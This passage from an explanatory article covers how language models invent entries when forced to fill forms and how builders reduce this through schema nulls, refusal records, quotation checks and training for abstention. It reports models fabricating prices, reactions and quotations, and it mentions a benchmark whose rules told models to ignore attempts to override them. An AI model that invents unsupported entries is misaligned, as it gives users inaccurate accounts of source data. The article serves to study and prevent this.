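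In those layers, feed-forward networks, which process each position in the text separately, push towards the forbidden word, while attention pushes slightly against it by the final layers. When the model used the word anyway, the push towards it was stronger and the push against it was weaker. Rana also replaced one layer's internal state at a time with the state from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, doing this at the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. In layers 0 to 17 it had almost no effect.

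A popular explanation for failed bans is priming, which means that naming a word makes the model more likely to say it. Rana's results support this for a minority of cases:

| Effect of the ban on the forbidden word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough | 40% |

The ban also raised the probability in 13% of successes, so a rise doesn't always lead to failure. In most failures, the ban had too little effect.

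The paper first appeared in January 2026, and Rana later reran all the experiments to correct errors. The first version classified failures by certain signs without checking how often those signs also occur in successes. One supposed sign of priming, more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", turned out to occur in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Summaries of the first version may therefore describe priming differently.

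### From a forbidden word to a forbidden kind of entry

A ban often has too little effect when the model assigns a high probability to an answer, and this finding is more relevant here than priming. "Do not add information" can't prime the model to write a price, because it doesn't mention £13.95 or any other price. Rana's suggestion to avoid naming the forbidden word doesn't help either, because the prompt already does that.

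The nearest equivalent of semantic pressure in a form is the total probability of all unsupported entries for a cell. Suppose a model gives £13.95 a probability of 0.02, all possible prices together 0.95, and "not stated" 0.05. No single price is likely, but the model will almost certainly enter one. If Rana's pattern holds for forms, a ban would often fail in this cell. But nobody has fitted the curve to forms, so its 39% isn't a forecast for the supplier table.

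Results may differ for "do not add information", because it is harder to follow than a ban on a word. A banned word is easy to check for, since it is either in the answer or not. To follow the general ban, the model has to compare each entry with the note, and it may fail to detect that a price is missing.

However, Rana's prompts asked the model to withhold a correct answer. No single word other than "Paris" is a good answer to the question about France. A table that accepts "not stated" gives the model an honest alternative, so the ban should be easier to follow there. A required number field that doesn't allow null is closer to the Paris prompt, because the field must be filled and the ban rules out every value that fits.

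A tester with an open-weight model can measure the effect of an instruction not to add information. Using notes known to omit the price, the tester records the probability that the model writes "not stated" or null in the price cell, with and without the instruction. If the two probabilities are nearly the same, the instruction has little effect.

### A game in which bans work

Models follow some bans very well. In the game Taboo, a player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using five related words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models play it with 194 Italian cards. Each description could have up to 30 words, and words with the same root as a forbidden word counted as violations.

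| Model | Valid descriptions, forbidden words not mentioned | Valid descriptions, forbidden words listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | – | 97.4% |

Compliance still rose sharply when the prompt named all the forbidden words, so a ban can work even when it names the words it forbids. The effect of reasoning is less certain, because Candussio and colleagues' reasoning runs also used a setting that discourages the model from repeating words. Since the forbidden words appear in the prompt, that setting may have helped the model avoid them.

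The two studies used different models and different tasks. A player with 30 words can describe a beach without saying "sand", while Rana's model had to answer in a single word. Both results fit the idea that a ban works better when the model has another acceptable way to complete the task. For a form, that would mean telling the model what to write instead of a guess.

### Does the wording matter?

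Prompt-writing advice is often to say what to do instead of what not to do. Tang (2026) agrees in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* that positive rules appear easier to follow, presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress its usual approach. But Tang inferred this from the results and didn't compare positive and negative versions of the same rule.

The main experiment asked models to write programs under six rules. Four were ordinary, and two required the model to depart from the approach it would probably take by default. The models followed the ordinary rules 99.8% of the time and the other two 90.5% of the time. Writing the same rules as terse tags, short phrases or full sentences made no detectable difference, and overall compliance stayed between 96.3% and 97.2%.

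A follow-up gives some evidence that negative wording is not the cause. Tang gave Opus eight rules that each banned a common programming tool or technique, such as "no logging module (use print)". The model followed seven of them in all nine runs. In every run it broke the eighth, which banned a whole Python library for handling web addresses. It fetched pages by other means, as required, but still used one of the library's functions to split an address into parts. The strength of the model's habit, or the breadth of this ban, seems to matter more than negative wording.

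One of Tang's tasks also had conflicting rules, like the office manager's. One rule required CSS Modules, which keep a web page's styling in a separate file, and another required the whole program to be in a single file. Tang attributes five failures to this conflict and calls it a flaw in the prompt. But every run of that task included both rules, so the conflict may explain more than those five failures.

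Adding content to a rule can help even if rephrasing it doesn't. McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of system rules on 99 matched cases in which the user asked the model to break the rule. Across 32 model configurations, models followed a plain rule in 78.3% of cases. Adding clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised this to 93.2% overall and from 33.1% to 70.6% for Qwen 3 235B. Tang changed only how the rules were expressed, whereas McCauley and colleagues also added instructions for handling a conflict.

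The third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the average was 85.0%. A model now had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal, so this score doesn't necessarily mean that models broke the rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, but it may have kept the original rule just as often. The same problem can arise when a prompt asks for "not stated" and the model writes "N/A".

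Models followed broad bans less often than narrow ones in McCauley and colleagues' tests. They followed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools but one 70.4%, and a ban on all tools 53.2%. "Do not add information" is also a broad ban. The comparison is loose, because a ban on all tools may also prevent the model from doing what the user wants at all.

The benchmark also includes a rule against adding unsupported details to a record, similar to the office manager's. This is one of four tests of accurate reporting, which averaged 84.5% overall. The test about omitting required details averaged 68.7%, so the other three, including the one on added details, averaged about 90%. In these tests, the system message clearly outranked the user, and the model could decline the request in its own words. Neither is true when a model is simply told to fill in a required form.

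### Rewriting the supplier prompt

A better prompt tells the model which instruction takes priority and what to write in a blank. Experiments on similar tasks support some possible changes, while others are only reasonable guesses. None of the results below comes from the supplier table.

| Change to the prompt | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the five rows with "List the suppliers named in the note" | Tested on lists | Barali and Paudel's models listed too many items less often when the prompt gave no number |
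| If a number is necessary, write "up to five suppliers" | Tested on lists | The same models listed too many items less often with "up to" than with a plain number |
| Add "Use only the note, and say when it doesn't give a value" | Tested in prose | A similar instruction nearly eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's tests |
| Add "Leaving a blank is acceptable and often correct" | Tested on pain ratings | Similar words in De and Pavuluri's prompts made a large difference for one of seven models |
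| Add "If you can't fill a cell without guessing, leave the gap" | Untested in forms | McCauley and colleagues' rules worked better with clauses about conflicts |
| Replace the general ban with "Enter a price only if the note gives it for that supplier" | Untested | Narrow tool bans worked better than broad ones |

The manager could combine several of these changes and keep the five-row table:

> Fill in the table using only the note. Use one row for each supplier the note names, and leave any other rows blank. If the note doesn't give a supplier's price or contact, write "not stated" in that cell. Accuracy matters more than filling every cell.

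The full wording is untested and could make a model too cautious, so the manager should also try it on notes that give every price.

The prompt also works only if the table accepts text in the price column. If a schema requires a number there, someone has to change the schema too.

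## How to change the form and check what comes back

Some models invent entries because the form has no valid way to record a gap, so a builder should first add one to the schema. The later fixes take more work: adding a way to reject a whole document, asking separately what the source contains, checking each entry, using code to copy existing data, and training the model further.

### Make a blank legal

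This schema describes the office manager's five-row table with a stock column added:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "suppliers": {
      "type": "array",
      "minItems": 5,
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "supplier": {"type": "string"},
          "price": {"type": "number"},
          "contact": {"type": "string"},
          "stock": {"type": "string", "enum": ["in stock", "sold out"]}
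        },
        "required": ["supplier", "price", "contact", "stock"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["suppliers"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

No accurate record of the note fits it. This version accepts one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["suppliers_found", "nothing_to_extract"]},
    "suppliers": {
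      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "supplier": {"type": "string"},
          "price": {
            "type": ["number", "null"],
            "description": "Pounds per box. Null if the note gives no price for this supplier."
          },
          "contact": {
            "type": ["string", "null"],
            "description": "Null if the note names no contact for this supplier."
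          },
          "stock": {"type": "string", "enum": ["in_stock", "sold_out", "not_stated"]}
        },
        "required": ["supplier", "price", "contact", "stock"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["status", "suppliers"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Price and contact can now be null, the stock list has an escape value, and the table has no minimum length. If the note names no suppliers, the model can enter `nothing_to_extract` and return an empty list. The record for Orrell's becomes `{"supplier": "Orrell's", "price": null, "contact": null, "stock": "in_stock"}`.

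The fields are still required, so a field missing from the output indicates an error rather than a blank value. OpenAI's service accepts only schemas in which every field is required, and its guide recommends a type that includes null for optional fields.

In the guide's example, the type of a temperature unit allows null, but its closed list contains only "F" and "C". Under standard JSON Schema rules, a value must satisfy both conditions, so a validator would reject null. Adding a text value such as `not_stated` to the list avoids the problem. The underscore also helps, because Anthropic warns that Claude may change the capitalization of a closed-list value, typically in a word that follows a space. A program that looks for "Not stated" could then miss "Not Stated".

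The status field comes first because OpenAI's service returns fields in the order of the schema. The model therefore generates the status before any entries that might lead it to add more rows. This is a reasonable precaution, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Google Cloud's *Structured output*, a guide for developers, explains that marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and that a model without enough context will answer mainly from its training data. The guide recommends nullable fields to reduce hallucinations. In its example, a weather forecast gives no wind speed for Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and the sample output has null for all three. Humidity is an optional field, so the output omits it on the days without a figure. The guide gives no measurements of how much nullable fields help.

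For input that doesn't fit the schema at all, OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence. Neither would be valid in the first schema's price field, so someone must fix the schema before this advice can work.

Large forms may run into service limits. Anthropic allows each request at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, including nullable fields, and at most 24 optional fields. The supplier schema has only two nullable fields, but a tax return with over 1,300 fields could easily exceed the limit. For an over-complex schema, Anthropic suggests making fields required and having Claude supply a default, which could bring back misleading fillers. It also suggests splitting the form into several requests, which keeps the nulls. A builder can also use text fields that accept "not stated" and have code convert that to null.

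### Check that the model uses the blank

Usman found that, for the posts without visible replies, GPT-5.5 used the escape values every time and Claude Opus 4.8 used them in 91% of outputs, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%. The nine open-weight models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of outputs. Usman advises measuring the rate for such models before relying on the repair. A new kind of document also needs its own measurement, because the rate can differ between kinds, and Sonnet invented nothing on the support tickets.

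Usman also proposes a linter, a program that scans a schema for faults, to flag every required closed list without an escape value. It would have caught the 100% results from the forms with required fields, but not every 100% result in the paper, although Usman says it would. Six open-weight models also invented reactions in 100% of the forms that had escape values, which the linter would not have flagged.

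A linter is still worth having because it takes little effort. It could also flag lists with a minimum length, and required number, date and true-or-false fields that don't accept null.

### Let the model reject the whole document

Nulls suit a note with a missing price. They suit a delivery receipt sent by mistake less well, because a table full of nulls looks like a successful extraction. Opus handled a similar problem by returning a small refusal record of its own design, and Usman recommends training models to do this. A builder doesn't have to wait for that, because the schema can define the refusal in advance:

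```json
{"result": {"status": "cannot_extract", "reason": "wrong_document"}}
```

The schema gives `result` two permitted forms, the supplier table or this refusal. OpenAI doesn't allow such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the example puts it inside a field. Google uses the same arrangement in a content moderation example, with one set of fields for spam and another for everything else. A closed list of reasons makes it easy for a program to decide what to do next.

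The receiving program then has four outcomes to handle:

| What comes back | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| A complete record | Check the values and save it |
| The refusal defined in the schema | Send the document to a person or ask the sender for the right one |
| A safety refusal from the service | Record it separately, since it isn't about missing data |
| Output cut off at the length limit | Try again with a higher limit |

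OpenAI puts safety refusals in a field called `refusal`. Anthropic marks them with a stop reason but sends them with HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and the text may not match the schema. A program that checks only for failed requests will try to read the refusal as a supplier table.

No published test appears to measure whether giving a model the option to refuse reduces invented entries. The option could also do harm if the model rejected a usable note because one price was missing. The schema's description should therefore reserve refusal for documents that have no information for any field, and a test should include complete and partly complete notes to count needless refusals.

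The builder also cannot assume that a model will refuse when it should. Parekh and colleagues conclude from their document audit that the surrounding software has to detect incomplete work. The program can at least keep a list of the documents it sent and check that each one has a record or a refusal. That would catch a skipped document, but not a record the model made up entirely.

### Ask what the source contains first

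Some models fail to use an escape value when filling in a form but may still identify missing information when prompted about it directly. A two-step system therefore prompts the model to check whether the source contains the information for a field, and requests a value only if the answer is yes.

Lee and colleagues' two-step results were about accuracy on reasoning problems. Sommer, Till and Matthes (2026), in *sebis at CRF Filling 2026*, came closer to testing whether models invent entries. They used MedGemma-27B, an open-weight medical model, to fill in research forms from emergency notes about patients with breathing difficulties. Most fields on these forms should say "unknown". For each field, the model first answered "y" or "n" to whether the note had the information. An "n" automatically produced "unknown". After a "y", the model could choose a value or "unknown", so a mistaken "y"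 didn't force it to invent an entry.

Sommer and colleagues report percentages for correct entries, false positives and misses. These add up to 100% in every row, so they are shares of all three outcomes combined rather than the usual rates. The last two columns below express them relative to the number of real entries, which is correct entries plus misses.

| Setup | False positives, as reported | False positives per real entry | Real entries found |
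|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 92% | 12.1 | 96% |
| Two steps | 66% | 1.9 | 77% |
| One step, with examples | 50% | 1.0 | 81% |
| Two steps, with examples | 45% | 0.8 | 73% |

Without examples, the extra question removed most of the false positives but also made the model miss many more real entries. With ten worked examples per field in the prompt, the question made a smaller difference. The examples alone did more than the question alone, perhaps because they showed the model how often "unknown" was the right answer.

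The results with examples may be inflated, because Sommer and colleagues took both the examples and the development forms from the official training data, which had only ten notes. The complete system's main accuracy score was 0.60 on the development forms and 0.55 on the official test. Not all the false positives are inventions, since the model often treated a negated or distant mention as evidence. The one-step model without examples missed almost nothing and filled in far too much, although Sommer and colleagues describe it as overly conservative.

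Model size may also matter. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) split eight dam licences into 209 passages and asked for 17 facts from each. One method first asked the model to answer "YES", "NO" or "MAYBE" for every field. They report that methods with a validation step scored below 0.15 out of 1 in small models but 0.64 at 14 billion parameters. They tested no models between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so the change could come anywhere in that range.

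Yoon and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not how often models filled fields that should have stayed blank. But they warn that perfect recall in a small model can be a sign that it is inventing entries, since a model that fills every field never misses one.

The extra step also takes time. Sommer and colleagues asked about each field separately, which means at least 100 requests for a form with 100 fields. Yoon and colleagues instead put all 17 fields in one question. *Schema-grounded* memory systems for AI assistants divide the work the same way, and *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that this lets software retry one faulty value without regenerating the whole record. The paper also concedes that in a single pass the model can process all the fields together and avoid contradictions.

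*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a method that needs only two requests per document, whatever the size of the form. The first request fills every slot, which is where the paper says "completion pressure" occurs. The second lists the values found in the document. If the first gives a price for Orrell's and the second finds none, the system assigns that price lower confidence. Both requests could still make the same mistake, especially if they use the same model.

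### Require a quotation for every entry

A model can also support each entry with words copied from the source, which software then looks up. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for collecting data on battery ageing, states the rule formally. For each field `f`, the model returns a value `v`, a quotation `e` and the document it came from. The value can be `⊥`, which means "not stated". Otherwise the output must satisfy:

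`if v ≠ ⊥, then e occurs in the source and e entails v`

Ordinary code can check whether the quotation occurs in the source. Whether it entails the value, meaning that the value must be true if the quotation is, is much harder to check. The difference shows up in four possible entries for the supplier table:

| Entry | Quotation supplied | Exact match? | Correct entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £13.95 for Orrell's | "Orrell's want £13.95 a box" | No | No |
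| £13.75 for Orrell's | "Dunmore Supplies quoted £13.75" | Yes | No |
| Joan Pike for Dunmore | "Their contact is Joan Pike" | Yes | No |
| £14.20 for Kettering | "Kettering Paper want £14.20 per box" | No | Yes |

The check catches the invented quotation but misses the two real quotations attached to the wrong supplier. It also rejects a correct price because the model wrote "per" instead of "a".

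Invented strings are common enough to make this check worthwhile. Parekh and colleagues note that an automatic text search would have rejected the phrases Gemini invented in their audit. The check would also catch a celebrity's age taken from training data, even though an encyclopedia would confirm it.

But matches can fail for reasons other than invention, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often a model invents entries. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12% of 5,427,588 quotations about plants and animals appeared word for word in their source texts. One field accounted for 37% of the failures, because its evidence came from a different part of the database. Other quotations failed because the database stored quotation marks with an extra backslash.

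Tables cause similar false alarms. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counted 7.7% of quotations as hallucinated when it required 80% similarity to the source. Excluding text from tables and figures lowered the share to 1.4%.

Allowing near matches is risky with numbers. "£13.95" and "£13.75" share five of their six characters in the same order, so a common similarity formula scores them as 83% similar. A program with an 80% threshold would accept the invented price for Orrell's as a match for Dunmore's. A safer program ignores differences in spacing and punctuation but requires every digit to match.

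Checking entries against quotations from the source can also remove correct ones. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) required a quotation for every non-null value taken from satellite test records. Software confirmed that each quotation existed and matched the value's numbers and units, then applied further rules for particular fields. These checks turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, but they also removed some correct values. Asking for quotations also caused new errors. The researchers wrote the final rules after inspecting the mistakes, so they call their own scores optimistic.

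Verification is especially likely to delete correct entries when the facts behind them are spread across a document. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that a model often found the right information, but the verification step deleted it because no continuous passage stated it. Letting the model support one entry with two or three short quotations should reduce this loss.

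Quotations that are real but entered in the wrong place need different checks. For invoices, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends looking for a value near a label such as "Amount Due:", and testing whether the items add up to the subtotal and the invoice date comes before the due date. For the supplier table, code could require the supplier's name in the same sentence as the price. That would reject Dunmore's price if it were entered as Orrell's. But the same rule would also reject "Their contact is Joan Pike" as evidence for Kettering, because the sentence doesn't name the supplier, so a person should review any entry that fails before it is set to null.

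*VERGE* (2026), a system for finding symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes, checks blanks as well as entries. After matching the quotation, it tests whether the text supports the claim. A claim about family history, for example, must involve a biological relative. If the model reports a symptom as absent but the note contains good evidence of it, *VERGE* sends the claim back. A supplier program could do the same when the model returns null for a price and the note has a pound sign next to that supplier's name.

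Builders who use Claude have to add the quotation as an ordinary field, because Anthropic's citation feature doesn't work with its JSON outputs. The field should accept an empty string, so it doesn't count as another nullable field.

### Let code copy what is already structured

A model can't alter data that never passes through it. If the office manager's firm has a database of supplier contacts, the model only needs to identify Dunmore in the note, and code can look up the telephone number.

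In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang (2026) measured the benefit in a travel-booking system, where an AI agent had to present flight lists from real booking services to the user. Hoang ran 50 queries in four ways, for 200 trials. When the model rewrote the data as a formatted table, as JSON, or as JSON with an enforced schema, it corrupted 11% to 13% of the cells on average. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows.

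In the fourth version, software sent the flight data straight to the user's screen alongside the model's text. This version was 3.8 times as fast as the formatted table and corrupted no cells. Hoang acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model never rewrote the data.

The formats did differ on the longest lists. In one format the model sometimes left out flights without warning, and in another the connection dropped. The model completed those lists only with the enforced schema, which took 1.5 times as long.

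Most of these errors are bad copies and omissions, so the 11% to 13% isn't a rate of invented entries. The repair also doesn't help with facts that exist only in prose, such as the prices in the manager's note. But where part of a form can come from a database, a builder should make this change early, because the model can then no longer invent those entries. The model can still pick the wrong supplier, so the program should accept only names in the database.

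### Train the model to leave blanks

Training comes last because it takes the most work and has the least direct evidence. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model to return null in forms and then measured how often it still invented entries. The closest work rewards models for declining to answer questions.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) does this for questions about time. The model gets 0.5 points for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags and 1 point for writing "No Answer" when a question has none. It gets no content points for a wrong answer or for writing "No Answer" when an answer exists, which discourages it from declining everything. An invented answer in the right tags still earns 0.5, while an honest explanation without the tags probably earns nothing. This does no harm here because the model can write "No Answer" inside the tags, but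 the same scheme would reward invention on a form that doesn't allow blanks.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the size of the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate rewards could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Function calls are closer to forms, and the results there are less encouraging. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training models to reason made them invent more tool calls. Existing remedies reduced the inventions but made the models worse at reasoning. The paper calls for training that rewards abstention directly.

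A firm that wants to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, should use both complete forms and forms with correct nulls, then test on other forms, some with known blanks and some complete. OpenAI's fine-tuned models don't support limits on numbers, text patterns or list lengths in an enforced schema, so the firm would have to check those itself. Putting a few partly blank examples in the prompt is much cheaper, and Sommer and colleagues' results suggest trying that first.

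### Choose by the cost of each mistake

The right combination depends on what each error costs. Suppose a firm has 10,000 forms with ten fields each, and 5% of the fields are truly blank. That makes 5,000 blanks and 95,000 fields with a value in the source. The firm tests four setups, with these made-up results:

- Required fields: the model fills every blank.
- Escape values: it fills 20% of the blanks and wrongly leaves 0.5% of the other fields empty.
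- Escape values and a quotation check: 4% of the blanks end up with an entry, and 3% of the other fields end up empty.
- Refusal: the model fills in complete forms correctly and refuses any form with a gap.

If the blanks fall at random, about 60% of forms (0.95¹⁰) have no gaps. The refusing model breaks the other 40%, or about 4,013 records.

Suppose also that a false blank costs £1 and a broken record costs £2 because someone has to complete it by hand. The last four columns give the total cost as the cost of a false entry varies.

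| Setup | False entries | False blanks | Broken records | At £0.05 | At £1 | At £10 | At £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | **£250** | £5,000 | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| Escape values | 1,000 | 475 | 0 | £525 | **£1,475** | £10,475 | £100,475 |
| Escape values and quotation check | 200 | 2,850 | 0 | £2,860 | £3,050 | **£4,850** | £22,850 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 4,013 | £8,026 | £8,026 | £8,026 | **£8,026** |

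Which setup is cheapest depends on the cost of a false entry. Required fields are cheapest only if a false entry costs less than about 12p, as could be the case for a guessed colour in a shop's catalogue, where a blank would hide the product from a search. Escape values are cheapest from there to about £3, and the quotation check from £3 to about £26. Above that, as with the length of a prescription, a model that refuses is cheapest.

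The cost of a broken record can reverse that last choice. If nobody is available to complete the forms and each broken record costs £20, refusal costs about £80,000. The quotation check is then cheaper as long as a false entry costs less than about £387.

The distribution of the blanks also matters. If each form is either complete or entirely blank, as when a scan fails, the 5,000 blanks fill only 500 forms. Refusal then costs £1,000 at the original prices, and it is the best choice whenever a false entry costs more than about 53p. A firm should therefore count its forms with gaps as well as its blank fields.

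These totals leave out the time spent reviewing correct blanks. If a person reviews every field left empty after the quotation check, that is 7,650 fields, of which 4,800 are correctly blank. Reviewing all 7,650 at 50p each adds £3,825.

Firms that can't estimate the cost of a false entry can instead use the rule in *BatteryLake* and fill as many fields as possible while keeping the share of wrong entries below a set limit. In this example, invented entries make up 5% of all entries when fields are required, about 1% with escape values and 0.2% with the quotation check. A firm with a limit of 2% would therefore use escape values alone, while one with a limit of 0.5% would need the quotation check.
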